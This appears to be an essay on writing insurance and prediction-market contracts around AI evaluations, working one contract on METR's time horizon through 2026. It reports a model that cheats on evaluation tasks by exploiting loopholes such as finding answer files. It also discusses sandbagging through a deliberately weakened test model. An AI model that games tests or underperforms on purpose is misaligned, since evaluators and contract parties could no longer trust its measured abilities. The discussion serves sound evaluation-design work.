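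The proof assumes that the insurer has some chance of catching any profitable lie, that it never accuses an honest company, and that the company uses one model for the whole period. The second assumption is the least realistic, since the insurer must infer the model from a limited number of errors. Suppose it wrongly accuses honest companies 5% of the time and charges them the same penalty as dishonest ones. The penalty must then rise to $200/(0.30 − 0.05), or $800, and an honest company loses $40 on average. No penalty can deter lying if the two models behave so alike that the insurer accuses honest companies 30% of the time too.

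Companies can also split a risk into pieces. If refunds up to $100 are free for each account, ten accounts can issue $1,000 without a charge. Chen proposes adding together all accounts under common control, which restores the $500 charge. A catastrophe bond needs a similar rule. If it covers single events that cost more than $50 million, the terms must specify whether a month of related break-ins counts as one event or thirty.

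A company could also exploit unreadable outputs. In Chen's tests, a model called Kimi-K2.5 produced badly formatted actions about 36% of the time. The agent's software rejected them, so no refund went out and the insurer's system had nothing to charge for. If the contract treats such failures as safe behaviour, a company may save money by choosing the less reliable model. Chen would charge a fee for each failure and refer the failed action to a person. In the worked example, that fee has to be about $5,300 because the insurer's charges are very high compared with the value of the work. With those numbers, the company would do better not to use the agent at all, so the example is more useful for illustrating the incentive than for predicting what companies would do.

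Safety tests need a similar rule. If Marlin 2 answers a third of the dangerous requests with gibberish, the scorer should report those answers separately and not count them as refusals.

If the company chooses the data the insurer uses to calculate its charges, it can choose data that make the agent look safe. Chen does not resolve this problem. The insurer would probably have to collect its own sample.

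### Prevent the bad result, or hide it

A contract that makes a bad result expensive gives the developer a reason both to prevent it and to hide it. Suppose Marlin Labs' coupon rises by $4 million if Marlin 2 does badly on a safety test. Extra safety work would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a bad result from 30% to 10%. The work would save an expected $800,000 (20% of $4 million), so the company wouldn't do it. If the coupon rose by $20 million instead, the work would save an expected $4 million and be worth doing.

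But hiding the result now also saves $20 million. If the investors would discover this 25% of the time, getting caught has to cost Marlin Labs at least $80 million, compared with $16 million before.

| | Increase of $4 million | Increase of $20 million | $20 million, halved if the company reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is prevention worth $3 million? | No | Yes | No |
| Cost of getting caught that deters hiding | $16 million | $80 million | $40 million |

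A discount for honest reporting makes hiding a result less attractive, but in this example it also makes prevention unprofitable again. Better detection doesn't have that drawback. If the investors would discover a hidden result 80% of the time, a cost of $25 million is enough to deter hiding without a discount.

The easiest way to improve detection is to take the reporting away from Marlin Labs. An outside evaluator can run the test and send the result to both sides at once. For incidents, the company's systems can copy their logs to an independent custodian as they write them, so nobody can edit them after an accident. If missing logs leave a question open, the contract should decide it against the party that had to keep them.

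Marlin Labs could still give an outside evaluator a special version of the model, weakened if a high score would cost the company money. Training a model to stop at step 20 of a 32-step attack is much easier than faking a completed one, so the evaluator should repeat the test on the version that customers use.

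## Work one contract through: METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, sells no models and runs its own tests, so a contract on its best-known figure looks easy to write. Suppose two people agree on this one in early January 2026:

> Yes pays $1 if METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for any model by 31 December 2026.

The contract is invented, but METR's publications during the year are real, and several of them would have started an argument.

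METR is a fairly good source. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the big AI companies give it computing credits but no cash. A developer could withdraw its credits after a bad result, but developers don't pay the salaries of METR's staff.

### What the 24 hours measure

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The 24 hours in the contract mean three eight-hour days of human work, not the model's running time, which is usually several times shorter.

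METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For the remaining tasks METR uses estimates or times from its quality checks. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

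P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever b is, so h is the 50% time horizon. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the successes and failures. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore 4 hours.

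"Half the time" is an average across tasks with different success rates. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

### January and March: a new suite and a correction

At the end of January, METR (2026) replaced its task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, though only 5 of the 31 had measured human times. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some were too far behind to affect the trend.

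*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the leader, Claude Opus 4.5, stood at about five hours, so the first draft pays nothing on either suite. But METR's page still offers the old results next to the new ones. If a model had scored 25 hours on the old suite and 22 on the new, the Yes holder could have cited the old result and the No holder the new one. Clause 3 of the repaired contract below uses the set that METR labels as current.

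In early March METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting that discourages extreme curves. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) later explained, and older models' by less. Again, no model was near 24 hours. But if METR had posted 25 hours in February and cut it to 20 in March, the first draft would have paid Yes because METR did "report" 25 hours before the deadline. The No holder could fairly have complained that METR no longer believed that figure. Clause 7 prevents this by requiring the page to be read only once, at the end of the year.

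### May: "at least 16 hours"

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page. It gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

The first draft still pays the Yes holder nothing. The Yes holder could argue that "at least 16" doesn't rule out 24 and that the interval includes it, but that's a weak argument because METR reported 16. The notice would have caused a more serious dispute if the page had shown 30 hours for some model. The Yes holder could then have cited a reported figure above 24, while METR's own warning against relying on that figure would have supported the No holder.

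METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out, because the failures put an upper limit on its ability. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten that take people 16 hours each, and only those ten determine h, with b fixed at 1:

| 16-hour tasks completed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
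| 6 of 10 | 24 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

A sixth success would decide the contract. METR's actual fit is steadier because it uses every task, but near the top of the suite one more success can still decide a contract. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

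The suite's limit was 16 hours and the contract's threshold was 24, so the contract was partly a bet on whether METR would build a longer test in time. If a trader thought there was a 60% chance of that, and a 70% chance that some model would then pass 24 hours, Yes was worth 42 cents to them. A careful drafter could have noticed the problem early in the year, since METR (2026) described the new suite as "now nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

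### June: a model that cheats

In June METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, for example by finding the file with the answers. METR normally counts such a run as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This time it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

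| Cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon | First draft pays |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Yes |

The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Research & Development World quotes METR as saying of all three numbers, "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

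METR published all of these numbers, so the Yes holder could claim that METR "reported" 270 hours. The No holder could answer that METR's usual rule gives 11.3 hours and that METR stood by none of the numbers. I expect most panels would side with No, but the contract's wording doesn't settle the dispute.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for a contract. A model that completes three of the ten 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two has a horizon of 7 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 24 if METR leaves them out, and 64 if they count as successes. Leaving them out also rewards cheating, because a model that cheated on every task it couldn't do would have a perfect record. Counting them as failures does mean that a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have done honestly.

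OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, because it drew on confidential information. Slow approval could delay a result past a deadline, which is one reason for clause 11 to bar developers' staff from trading.

### November: a longer test

METR may publish no new results for months. In mid-August the latest entry on its page was still the one from 8 May, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. METR doesn't promise to test every model, and a test typically takes at least one or two weeks. Under the first draft, the contract settles No if METR publishes nothing new, although a Yes holder might object that a good enough model plainly existed. Clause 8 makes that rule explicit.

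On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results. The update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

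A work week is about 40 hours, so the first draft of the contract probably finally pays Yes. We can't be sure because Faisal doesn't give the success rate behind the phrase, and a 50% horizon has to come from METR's own figures.

The No holder could object that this isn't the test they bet on. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, Faisal notes, and they directly affect the result. If METR multiplied every human time by 1.5, a 16-hour horizon would become 24 hours with no change in what the model did. The Yes holder could reply that METR had already changed its suite in January, and that nobody can measure 24 hours with a test that stops at 16. The reply seems stronger because the contract named METR and not a suite, but clause 3 should have prevented the dispute.

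### Other numbers called horizons

METR also publishes time horizons for fields outside its main suite, and these can be much longer or shorter. A contract worded "METR reports a 50% time horizon" would cover all of them.

METR also has a newer measure, the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a language model quickly, and the estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR valued human work there at $150 an hour, so $3,300 buys 22 hours. A Yes holder could use that rate to claim a 24-hour horizon for a model that reached only $3,600.

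"Any model" is also too broad. METR's November report on Anthropic examined unreleased models with codenames such as Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The headline comparison in METR's report used a capability index. If the report had included a time horizon for Model 4, the contract's first draft would have counted a model that no trader could try.

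Other researchers use the same term for different tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. A contract on "Astra's 50% time horizon" that doesn't name METR could therefore settle on a figure in minutes or in days.

### The repaired contract

This version keeps the threshold and the deadline. Nobody could have written all of it in early January, because METR's page of current results didn't go live until 6 February.

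> **1. Payment.** Yes pays $1 if METR's public page of time horizons shows a 50% time horizon of 24.0 hours or more for at least one model at noon in New York on 31 December 2026 (the check time). Otherwise Yes pays nothing. No pays $1 minus whatever Yes pays.
>
> **2. Measure.** The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR predicts that a model succeeds half the time. Only METR's main figure for software tasks counts. If METR shows several, the exchange uses the one for tasks whose success METR can check automatically. Horizons in other fields, at other success rates or in money don't count, and neither do other people's estimates or recalculations of METR's data.
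>
> **3. Version.** The exchange uses the task suite and method that METR labels as current at the check time, even if METR introduced them after trading began.
>
> **4. Models.** Every model listed on the page counts, including early and preview versions. A model that appears only in another METR publication doesn't count.
>
> **5. Cheating.** A figure counts only if METR treated cheating runs as failures. METR decides which runs were cheating.
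>
> **6. Bounds and warnings.** A figure given as "at least" or "more than" a number counts as that number. The upper end of an interval never counts. If METR calls measurements above some level unreliable, any higher figure counts as that level. If METR says that a particular model's figure is not a robust measurement, that figure doesn't count.
>
> **7. Revisions.** Figures that METR replaced or removed before the check time don't count. The exchange accepts corrections of errors that METR posts by noon on 7 January 2027, but ignores new models, new runs and new suites after the check time.
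>
> **8. Silence.** If the page shows no qualifying figure, Yes pays nothing, whatever METR's reason for not publishing one.
>
> **9. Missing page.** If METR moves the page, the exchange uses the page at its new address. If the page is unavailable at the check time, the exchange uses the first available of these: its own latest copy from the previous 24 hours; Epoch AI's copy of METR's figures as it stood at the check time; or the first version of METR's page to return within 14 days, leaving out results added after the check time.
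>
> **10. Last resort.** If METR has withdrawn the page for good, or no other clause gives an answer, Yes pays its average price over the seven days ending 24 hours before the first public notice of the problem, weighted by the number of contracts in each trade. If fewer than 1,000 contracts traded in those days, the exchange averages the last 1,000 traded before the notice. The exchange stops trading as soon as it learns of the problem.
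>
> **11. Traders.** METR's staff and contractors, the staff of any company whose model METR lists or is testing, and anyone who knows an unpublished result may not trade. Nobody may hold more than 25,000 contracts in total that settle on this page.
>
> **12. Decision.** The exchange declares the outcome, with its evidence, within two business days after the period in clause 7 or 9 ends. Holders then have three business days to dispute it. A panel of three people with no stake in the outcome, named before trading opens, decides any dispute within ten business days, using the contract, the saved pages and METR's written answers. The panel publishes its reasons, and its decision is final.

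Clause 6 matters most. Under it, Mythos counts as 16 hours and none of Sol's figures count. A figure of 30 hours on the old suite would also have counted as 16, so the contract couldn't have paid Yes before METR built a longer test. Whether it pays Yes on the November results depends on the 50% horizon and the level above which METR calls the new suite unreliable, both of which METR's page has to show at the check time. With a horizon of 40 hours, the contract would pay Yes if that level were 30 hours, but not if it were 20.

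The Epoch AI copy in clause 9 is safer than a second laboratory's test would be. The numbers in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR, so switching to it doesn't change the measure, although the copy can lag behind the original.

The parties could instead have lowered the threshold to fit the old suite. Twelve hours would have been a natural choice, and Opus 4.6's time horizon was then measured at about 12 hours.

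### How forecasters handled the same measure

Ajeya Cotra made a forecast close to this contract on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anyone who agreed with her, and was sure that METR would publish in time, should have valued Yes at about 50 cents. By 5 March she thought that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. (She now works at METR, so clause 11 would bar her from trading.)

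She also wrote that she didn't take Opus 4.6's 12 hours literally. A forecaster can account for that doubt by adjusting a probability, but an exchange has to pay out on a specific number. Her 80th percentile is 2.7 times her 20th. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, narrowed to the same 60% level, spans a factor of roughly three, assuming its errors are about symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The uncertainty about one existing model was therefore as large as her uncertainty about a whole year of progress.

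The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of experts and practised forecasters asked about the 80% horizon, which keeps a question answerable for longer than a 50% horizon would. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, well inside the old suite's range. But 4 hours is only two doublings from 16 hours, or about seven months at the current pace. Faulty tasks also distort an 80% horizon more easily. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect model succeeds at 85%, which is only 5 points above the 80% threshold but 35 points above the 50% one.

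Other forecasters have used indirect methods to estimate time horizons above the ceiling. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Though such a conversion is a reasonable way to form an opinion, it's a poor basis for settling a contract because it assumes, without testing, that a pattern seen in models METR could measure continues in models it couldn't.

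### What wording can't repair

The repaired contract can settle only one way for Sol, but nobody knows how long a task Sol can do without cheating. If Sol's real horizon is 50 hours, holders of No are paid even though the model was good enough. Cheating that METR misses counts as success, so the contract could also wrongly pay holders of Yes.

Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so making the tasks ten times as long would keep the suite long enough for only about one more year. Measuring how long humans take on longer tasks is also expensive. If three people each spend 160 hours on a task at $150 an hour, the task costs $72,000, and thirty such tasks cost more than $2 million. This expense may be why METR relies so heavily on estimates instead of measured times, a limitation that no contract clause can remove.

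The new tasks also show how much the horizon leaves out. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam estimates from company data that the horizon on real internal work, at an 80% success rate, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons on METR's scale, estimated from a capability index, are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap exists because METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. The rest is basis risk for anyone who buys the contract to protect against AI replacing research staff.

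For a 2027 contract, the parties should ask METR above what time horizon its new suite becomes unreliable, set the threshold at no more than half that level, and choose a deadline a few months away. If the threshold is above the suite's reliable range, the contract again becomes a bet on METR's next test.
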